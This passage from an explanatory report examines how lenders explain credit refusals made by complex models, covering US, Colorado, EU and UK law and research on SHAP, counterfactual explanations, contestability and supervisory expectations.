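Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls short by 5 points on income, 25 on credit history and 12 on savings. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 30, 28 and 15. If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison yields credit history and savings, and the second yields income and credit history. An applicant who received the second notice might try to earn more, although income accounts for little of their shortfall against people who only just passed.

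An analyst makes the same choice when picking a reference population for SHAP. For a scorecard like this one, the shortfalls are the SHAP values with their signs reversed. But both methods assume that each factor has its own points, and Model A's factors don't, because the effect of a default depends on income. Lenders may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar", but the commentary provides no test of similarity for a model without separate points to compare.

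### Two circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers lenders whose algorithms make it difficult or impossible to identify why they refused someone. According to the circular, the duty to give reasons is the same for every technology, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender also cannot use its failure to understand its own methods as a defence.

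According to a footnote, post-hoc explanations approximate the model, so the lender had to be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This was too sweeping, since a lender can check a counterfactual exactly by running the changed application through the model. Requiring accuracy also didn't go far enough, because even exact SHAP values can mislead, as Model A's do about the guarantor.

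A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed vague reasons. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, but the circular explained that ticking the closest one was not enough if it was inaccurate. If an algorithm had refused someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to add details to "purchasing history", such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought.

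On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had a strong enough claim to rely on guidance that wasn't binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It complained that many of the documents went beyond the statutes, but made no specific objection to either circular. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB didn't question the conclusions of any of the documents in its notice.

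Lenders' legal duties are largely unchanged, because the circulars explained existing law and could not create new obligations. The requirements for specific, principal and accurate reasons come from the act, Regulation B and the commentary, none of which makes an exception for complex models. The warning against ticking the closest box also comes from the regulation, in an appendix that gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

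The withdrawal matters more for cases that the regulation doesn't settle. A lender can now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough, and the CFPB no longer has a published position against that view. The CFPB also announced that it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance during its review. A lender with a poor explanation method therefore has less reason to fear CFPB action, though other federal agencies and state attorneys general can still enforce the law.

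### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, and neither amendment appears to alter the notices. Its own summary, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists three changes in the rule of 22 April:

- The regulation now states that the act does not cover disparate impact, meaning a policy that treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more than others.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate.
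- Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, and for-profit lenders face additional conditions.

The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. On 29 October, two organisations challenged these three changes in a federal court in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which is representing the organisations. Lenders will still have to send the notices whatever the court decides.

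The second amendment, of 1 May, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to the regulator about small business loans, but it did not change the notices.

The change on disparate impact may still make the notices less useful. One of their original purposes was to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to explain their decisions. Suppose a civil rights group collects thousands of notices and finds that a lender often gives the applicant's neighbourhood as a reason, and that most of these applicants are Black. Under the old regulation, the group could have argued that the policy had a discriminatory effect and no legitimate business justification. Under the new one, it would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of their race, and a truthful notice that names the neighbourhood doesn't provide that evidence.

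### Key factors in a credit score

Many lenders buy a credit score and use it as one input to their own decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses such a score in refusing an applicant must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. In a passage quoted in the CFPB's second circular, the act defines these factors as the reasons that adversely affected the person's score, in order of importance. The list is normally limited to four factors, but a fifth is allowed if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit.

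Key factors explain one output of the scoring company's model, the credit score. They don't explain the lender's decision, which may depend on things the score leaves out. Someone might have a score of 640 because of two late payments (the key factors) and be refused because their income is too low for the loan (the principal reason). The CFPB commentary therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The applicant needs both the key factors and the principal reasons, and has to understand that they explain different outputs.

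This act requires employers, landlords and insurers, as well as lenders, to notify people of unfavourable decisions based on a credit report, and to disclose the key factors in a credit score if they used one. Only creditors must give the principal reasons for the decision itself.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado has extended some of these protections to other automated decisions. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the state's earlier AI act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm said the new law would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delayed it.

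The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. After an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The company must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. People can ask to correct false data, but not predictions or scores.

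None of these disclosures describes the decision function. A company may tell the applicant which product and what kinds of data it used without revealing how the product combines the data. It may also withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant that it has withheld something.

The act itself doesn't require companies to give the "principal reasons" for a result, but the draft rules that the state published in August would have. The draft also ruled out generic references to "internal policies", according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The law firm Fisher Phillips said that a company would break the draft rules if it could not explain how the AI had influenced the decision, how it had used the person's data, or why it had produced the result. An employer could not use a product for decisions in Colorado if the vendor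 couldn't supply the reasons for individual outputs. The state had adopted its rules by early December. They cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending, and specify when a company may refuse a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly came closest to regulating expertise in its rules on human review. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can request a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply defer to the system. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, its categories of input and the principal factors behind the output. The act doesn't specify what the training should cover, so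 a reviewer may never learn how an analyst's settings affect the list of factors.

Lenders can send a single notice if the federal one also contains what Colorado requires. A notice that gives only "recent default" as its explanation would have to add at least a description of the system's role and the applicant's rights. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act, so an applicant who receives a poor explanation cannot sue under it.

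### The logic involved: EU data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, at least those that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "logic" meant how the system works in general or the reasons for a particular decision.

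The EU's Court of Justice answered much of that question on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing inadequate. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, to explain it. The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. People can therefore question the scoring company, which knows more about the model than the company that refused them.

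The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and it had to let her tell which of her personal data the company had used and how. The complexity of the process did not excuse the company from explaining it. The ruling combines both kinds of explanation, because principles are general but the company had to explain the ones it actually applied to her.

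For Model A's refused applicant, such an explanation might read: "When an applicant has a high income, we check for recent defaults. You have one. Without it, we would have approved you." The first sentence describes part of the decision function, and the rest concerns the individual. The lender would probably not have to mention that it checks low earners for a guarantor, since that principle played no part in this result. The right therefore requires the lender to disclose more than a US notice does, but the explanation may still leave out half of Model A.

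The Court also held that handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The experiments with an eight-feature pricing formula support this, since seeing the formula made people worse at predicting what the model would do. But the Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind.

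The Court left it to the national court to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case. A single counterfactual may not be enough. "Without the default, we would have approved you" is true of Model A and many other models, so it doesn't identify the principle the lender applied. It would be better to describe several variations, for example by also telling CK that a guarantor would have made no difference.

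Companies often refuse to explain their models because they regard them as trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore need someone who can read a model. National law cannot deny access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved. The judgment is stricter than Colorado's act, which lets the company withhold the information and notify the consumer.

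### Credit applications under newer EU laws

The GDPR right may not apply if an employee makes a genuine decision with a model's help. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) closes much of this gap because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026 to most consumer loans of up to €100,000.

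The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Of these laws, the directive most plainly requires both kinds of explanation. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive treats all of these as part of a right to human intervention, so an automatically generated letter may not be enough, and the lender needs staff who can discuss the result.

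But European applicants have to ask for the reasons. When a lender refuses an application, Article 18 requires it to tell the consumer about the refusal, any automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The lender doesn't have to include its reasons in that first message. Americans receive either the reasons or instructions for getting them without having to ask, but the reasons may be only a few words, whereas a European who asks should get a fuller answer.

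Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision with serious effects on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The company must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken", but the article does not require it to explain the system's general logic. The act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud.

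It is less clear when this right begins to help loan applicants. Under the act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the parts of the act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. It did not propose changing the date of Article 86, which is in a later chapter. But if the classification doesn't yet apply, a lender can argue that no credit model is legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover its applicants. Applicants who depend on the right may have to wait until December 2027, though a cautious lender would act as if it already existed.

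The delay should make little difference for most consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a broader explanation. Article 86 matters more for mortgages, which the directive excludes, especially when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

### The United Kingdom

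The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. They cover significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Companies may now make such decisions more freely, except when they use sensitive data such as health records, but they must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act doesn't require this information to include the principal reasons. A lender could argue that it has met its duty to inform people by telling them that it refused them automatically and what data it used, but people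 could demand more by invoking their right to information about the logic involved.

Financial firms must also follow the FCA's rules. Belton and colleagues noted in 2025, citing the FCA's 2024 update on AI, that its framework "does not speak directly to explainability of AI systems". The most relevant rules are in the Consumer Duty, which sets standards for how firms treat retail customers. Firms must meet customers' information needs and equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. These requirements concern results, so a lender could meet them with reasons for the decision, an account of the general logic, or both, depending on what its customers need.

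The Duty also requires firms, where appropriate, to test their communications and monitor whether they help customers. None of the US or EU provisions described here requires lenders to test whether people understand an explanation. The choice of measure matters, because in the FCA's experiment the letters that would have scored higher in a satisfaction survey made people worse at spotting faulty decisions.

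## Evidence from lending: whether the methods deliver what the law asks

To write a refusal notice, a lender has to work out which features lowered the applicant's score and then describe them in words a customer can understand. Researchers have tested the first step on real credit data, but there is much less evidence about the second.

### From a score to a reason

With a traditional scorecard, the first step is easy. Each feature earns points, and the lender can rank features by how many points the applicant lost compared with the maximum. Suppose income earns up to 70 points, credit history up to 75 and savings up to 40, and a refused applicant earned 30, 20 and 10. The losses are 40, 55 and 30, so credit history ranks first. Because the points are added together, anyone with the same credit history loses the same 55 points, whatever their income or savings.

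A complex model has no such points, so a lender may use SHAP values instead. The lender then has to reduce perhaps hundreds of numbers to about four reasons. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, reports in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) that many lenders group related features and give each group a reason code, a standard phrase such as "late payments". No regulation requires this grouping. FinRegLab explains that lenders do it to protect commercial secrets and make the notices easier to understand.

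In this invented example, the SHAP values are contributions to an applicant's predicted risk of default, in percentage points.

| Feature | SHAP value | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | +5 | high card balances |
| Credit enquiries in the past year | +4 | recent applications for credit |
| Payments 30 days late | +3 | late payments |
| Payments 60 days late | +3 | late payments |
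| Payments 90 days late | +2 | late payments |

A lender that ranked single features and gave two reasons would name the card balances and the recent applications. If it added up each group first, late payments would rank first, at +8. The grouped answer is better here, because the model spreads the effect of one problem, late payments, across three features. FinRegLab argues that grouping matters more for machine learning models than for older ones, because any handful of features in a machine learning model explains only a small part of the result.

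The lender's choice of groups also affects the answer. Suppose the applicant has a very old bank account, which lowers the predicted risk by 6 points. If the lender put it in a "credit history" group with the late payments, the group's total would be only +2, and credit history would fall to last place.

Reason codes leave out interactions between features. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice that lists only late payments omits the role of the balance. But if it listed the balance too, the customer might hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans. FinRegLab wrote that existing techniques could not directly identify such interactions. Shapley interaction values, an extension of Shapley values, do assign numbers to combinations of features, but someone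 would still have to explain those combinations in a few words.

### Testing the tools on credit models

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether explanation tools could find the features behind a refusal. FinRegLab ran the study with researchers from Stanford. They used credit bureau records for about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, and trained four models to predict serious payment problems over the following two years:

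- a logistic regression with more than 40 features
- a small neural network, also with few features
- XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, with 652 features
- a large neural network with the same 652 features

Seven companies that sell explanation tools applied them to these models, and the researchers added several free tools. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

Nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. In one test, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the features a tool had named, and checked whether the model would refuse them too. In another, they improved the named features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared this fall with the effect of changing features chosen at random, or features closely correlated with the named ones.

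Some tools did well on both tests, even for the complex models. The features identified by others did no better than random or correlated features, and improving them sometimes moved the predicted risk in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest for the complex models. Many tools based on SHAP did well but some did not, which FinRegLab attributes to differences in how they calculated the values and sampled the data. A lender therefore can't assume a tool is reliable just because it uses SHAP.

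In the first test, the features that the better tools named for one refusal also helped to predict refusals of similar people, which suggests that a local explanation can apply beyond the decision it explains. This is more encouraging than the mathematical results, which allow for much stranger models than these. But a tool can pass both tests and still name a feature that had no effect. For Model A's refused applicant, SHAP's top two features are the default and the missing guarantor. Both pass, because Model A refuses everyone else who has a default and no guarantor, and it would approve the applicant if both changed. Only changing them one at a time reveals that the guarantor makes no difference.

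The tools with the best results also tended to agree with one another. Most of their remaining disagreements about complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Agreement on a group is enough for a notice that says "late payments", but less useful to a validator who wants to know exactly how the model works.

No tool was best at every task, so someone at the lender has to choose one for each purpose and test it. Blattner and colleagues provide a way to test tools without knowing the true reasons. They could not test the step from features to reason codes, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some features. The hidden names also prevented the companies from using their knowledge of lending, and the models had been revised much less than a real lender's would be, so a skilled team might do better with its own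 data.

The study did not evaluate interpretable models as an alternative to post-hoc explanation, so it is less informative about them. The complex models generally predicted better than the simple ones and produced smaller racial disparities. But they also had many more features, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from complexity. Krishna and colleagues found no advantage for a neural network over a regression when both used the same small credit dataset. A fair test of Rudin's argument would give specialists all 652 features and time to build the best interpretable model they could.

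Some models fall between readable and unrestricted. One of the companies' models was a version of XGBoost with monotonicity constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises. Such a constraint makes explanations more informative. If an applicant knew that gaining a guarantor could never lower anyone's score, they could rule out Model B, which has the same SHAP values as Model A but lowers some people's scores for having one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues to constrain the internal logic of credit models during training so that they predict better and are easier to interpret.

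### Whether acting on the reasons would help

The second test comes close to the question of recourse, but an applicant's risk may not fall far enough for approval. Suppose an applicant has a predicted risk of 24%, and the lender approves only applicants below 15%. Improving the features named by a good tool might cut the risk to 19%, while improving random features would cut it only to 23%. The tool would pass the test, but the lender would still refuse the applicant. To find out which changes would be enough for approval, the lender has to run the changed application through the model.

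A search for counterfactuals also has to consider which changes are possible. Blattner and colleagues recorded how quickly and in which direction each feature could change, and the search could use such information. Features can also affect one another. Someone told that they have too many credit cards might close one, which would reduce their total credit limit and raise the share of it that they are using. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals often ignore such effects. Counterfactuals describe what would have to be different, but not how to bring it about. Some researchers therefore recommend searching for actions instead, using a causal model of how one change leads to others. This requires knowledge that neither the lender's model nor the standard explanation software contains.

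Advice can also go out of date. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a gradient-boosted model and a logistic regression on the German credit data. They took a typical applicant and generated counterfactuals that changed the first model's decision. Fewer than half also changed the second model's decision. A customer who spends a year following a lender's advice could therefore still be refused if the lender replaces its model in the meantime. This was a small experiment with two very different kinds of model, and more of the advice would probably still work with an updated version of the same model. A lender could remove the risk by promising to approve customers who make the stated change within a certain time.

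US notices don't have to offer any of this, and FinRegLab expects advice about the future to be harder to provide for machine learning models, with their many features and complicated relationships. The existing duty to name the principal reasons is easier to meet, and the study suggests that a carefully chosen tool can help.

### Grounds for overturning a refusal

Recourse takes the decision as correct and asks what the applicant should change. An applicant who contests a decision believes that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations provide weak grounds for this. They distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. It is normatively wrong if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically wrong if the applicant's true features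 justified approval, whatever happened later. In symbols, the correct decision given features $x$ is

$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Pr(\text{repays}\mid x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest chance of repayment that the lender accepts. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of this probability and the features in the lender's records, and either may be inaccurate.

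An explanation describes what the model does, but to conclude that the model is wrong, the applicant also needs a belief about what it should do. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of belief and assume, in the applicant's favour, that each is correct.

Using a counterfactual to judge a decision relies on the belief that similar people should get the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses someone with an income of £44,900 but would have approved them at £45,000. If both cases deserve the same decision, the model got one wrong. But the mistake may be the approval at £45,000, in which case the refusal should stand.

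With LIME, the belief concerns direction, for example that asking for a larger loan never makes repayment more likely. Suppose LIME nevertheless reports that the score rises with the size of the loan. If the model were right throughout the neighbourhood, its score would never rise with loan size. The closest such a curve can come to LIME's rising line is to stay flat, and the average squared gap between a flat curve and the line is at least the line's variance. The model must therefore be wrong somewhere nearby if

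$$\text{LIME's average squared error}<\operatorname{Var}(w_k z_k)$$

where $w_k$ is LIME's coefficient for loan size and $z_k$ is the loan size in the altered cases, whose features must vary independently. Even this shows only that a score is wrong. If the score rises from 0.20 to 0.25 when it should have fallen, and the threshold is 0.5, every decision may still be right.

An anchor can reveal an error when combined with the belief that certain facts are enough for approval. Suppose everyone with a salary above £100,000 should get the loan, and an anchor shows that the model refuses 95% of nearby cases with a recent change of job. If more than 5% of all nearby cases have both a salary that high and a recent change of job, the model must wrongly refuse some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this again shows only that there is an error somewhere in the neighbourhood. That seems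 too pessimistic, because an applicant who met a salary rule with no exceptions could show that the refusal was wrong without any anchor. In practice, though, such rules have exceptions. Freiesleben and colleagues note that large debts may outweigh a very high salary.

Since most models make errors somewhere near any given applicant, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence.

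The first is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong. In general,

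$$\Pr(\text{a randomly chosen model is wrong})\ge\min(\text{share approving},\ \text{share refusing})$$

This is a good reason for a second look. But the 40% is the minimum chance of error before anyone knows which model the lender picked and what it decided, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. Even if all the models agree, the decision may be wrong, because they may share the same mistake.

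The second proposal addresses false data. Applicants would see the records the lender used and could submit a limited number of altered versions to the model. If correcting an error led to approval, the lender could defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. This is the most practical of the three, and the FCA's experiment supports it, since most participants caught the false entry.

The third is evidence that was not among the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more features makes no more wrong decisions on average than an ideal model with fewer. They assume that the extra information is available for everyone, but real applicants would submit only what helps them, so a lender would have to allow for what they left out. The lender would also have no model for such evidence, so the applicant would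 have to persuade a person.

To provide all this, the lender would have to train many models, answer queries that might expose its methods, and pay staff to consider new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of it, because the regulation gives them a right to contest some automated decisions and they need evidence to use that right effectively. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment offers some support for access to queries, because it favoured telling people how different data would have changed the result, but it doesn't mention competing models.

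### How much evidence a challenge needs

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. An error in a nearby case could meet the first standard but not the second, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

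Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination by itself. If a lender would have approved the same application from a white applicant, the refused person has a reason to demand a review, even if some other change would have been smaller. But a lender that supplies only the closest counterfactual may never reveal this one. Discrimination may also show up only when several characteristics are changed together. A model might refuse an applicant who differed only in race or only in sex, yet approve one who differed in both. With three yes/no characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with six there are 63.

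Counterfactuals are much worse at revealing false data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she could calculate that she already met it and discover the error. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal the error. Like Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show her the data.

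Huang and Grote's main proposal is to let people query the model themselves. Even a limited number of queries would stop the lender from choosing which counterfactuals people see. For Model A, three queries would cover every change the refused applicant could make to a single feature, and seven would reveal the whole model, which is why lenders would want a limit. With twenty yes/no features, a few queries would reveal very little of the decision function, and the applicant would have to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help applicants. The proposal still requires expertise, but it provides an expert who works for the applicant.

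### When the lender chooses the explanation

A lender and a refused customer often have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues argue that this undermines local post-hoc explanations, even if the lender uses standard software and never lies. The lender can influence the reasons given by choosing the explanation method and its settings, the reference population and the model itself. Each choice may be defensible, and an outsider has no uniquely correct explanation to compare the result with.

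Their experiments show how much freedom this gives. For one person in a dataset on incomes, SHAP assigned great weight to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. In the German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactuals under a common type of complex model. On a medical dataset, a linear regression and a combination of decision trees made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even in those cases. A lender could therefore pick whichever of two similar models produced the more convenient reasons.

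Another test compared the SHAP explanations of two models. One recognised breast cancer with 96% accuracy, and the other was trained on random labels, so it had nothing real to learn. The explanations looked much alike, so a reader can't tell from a plausible-looking explanation whether a model is any good.

An examiner who reads the code might find a deliberate trick like the one Slack and colleagues built. Bordt and colleagues describe a harder problem, because the examiner would see only ordinary choices and would have to argue that one reasonable setting was better than another.

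They recommend that an examiner who can query the model ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. To look for discrimination, for example, the examiner could run a sample of applications through the model and compare approval rates between groups. This is sound advice for a regulator, but customers usually can't query the model, so explanations can still be useful to them. Some explanations are also harder to manipulate than others. A lender can choose which counterfactual to reveal, but anyone who can query the model can check whether it is true. A regulator could also require the lender to fix its method, settings and reason codes before it sees any applications. The lender could then no longer choose a convenient explanation for each customer, although it could still choose a convenient method.

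Blattner and colleagues also found that explanations were not the best way to make a model fairer. Some tools did identify features that accounted for much of the difference in outcomes between racial groups. But dropping a few of those features, lenders' traditional remedy, made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated methods that searched for accuracy and fairness together produced much better models, probably because they could adjust many features at once. A developer can therefore know which features matter most without knowing how to repair the model.

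### What supervisors ask of lenders

Bank supervisors care about the whole model, because a bank that lends based on bad predictions can lose a lot of money. They expect banks to document their models, have independent staff validate them, and monitor the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most of the guidelines they reviewed never mention explainability, although many of the requirements are hard to meet without it. They also found that these guidelines say little about what banks owe the customers affected by a model.

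In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued such guidance in 2011. The agencies expected staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions if the results made no sense. In a 2021 handbook, the OCC asked whether each model's level of explainability suited its use. Neither document set a test for explanations to pass. FinRegLab noted in 2023 that the guidance did not apply to nonbank lenders, though they must send the same refusal notices as banks.

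Authorities differ most over models that a bank buys. The 2011 US guidance allowed banks to rely more on testing how a vendor's model responds to changed inputs and comparing its results with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a bought model as unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. British firms would struggle to meet that rule, since they often lack deep knowledge of the systems they buy. The US approach is closer to what the research supports, because direct tests can reveal faults that explanations miss, but it works only if the vendor permits enough tests.

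Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of explanation methods: they can misrepresent the model, change sharply after small changes in the data, fail to apply to other cases, and look convincing when they are misleading, and there is no agreed standard for judging whether they are correct. The researchers still recommend using the methods for complex models, and using several together, because different readers have different needs. But agreement between methods proves little, as the case of Model A's applicant showed.

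Their more important proposals concern the model. Supervisors could ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under a variety of conditions. That would test Rudin's claim on each lender's own data. If the complex model was clearly and significantly better, a supervisor could allow it even though it fell somewhat short of the standard for explainability. In return, the lender would have to accept safeguards such as these:

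- frequent tests of whether the model's results remain stable, including tests by outsiders
- continuous monitoring, with automatic shutdown in extreme situations
- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it develops a serious fault

Supervisors could limit the types of loan for which banks use models to determine how much capital they must hold, or set a minimum for the result.

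These safeguards protect the bank and customers as a group better than they protect any one applicant. A model can be stable and accurate overall and still refuse someone because of a false record. None of the four safeguards would give that person the principal reasons for the refusal, so a US lender with such a waiver would still need a method that explains individual decisions.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that supervisors must train their own staff to assess what firms submit. They expect this to be difficult even for inherently interpretable models, and harder for the methods that explain complex ones.
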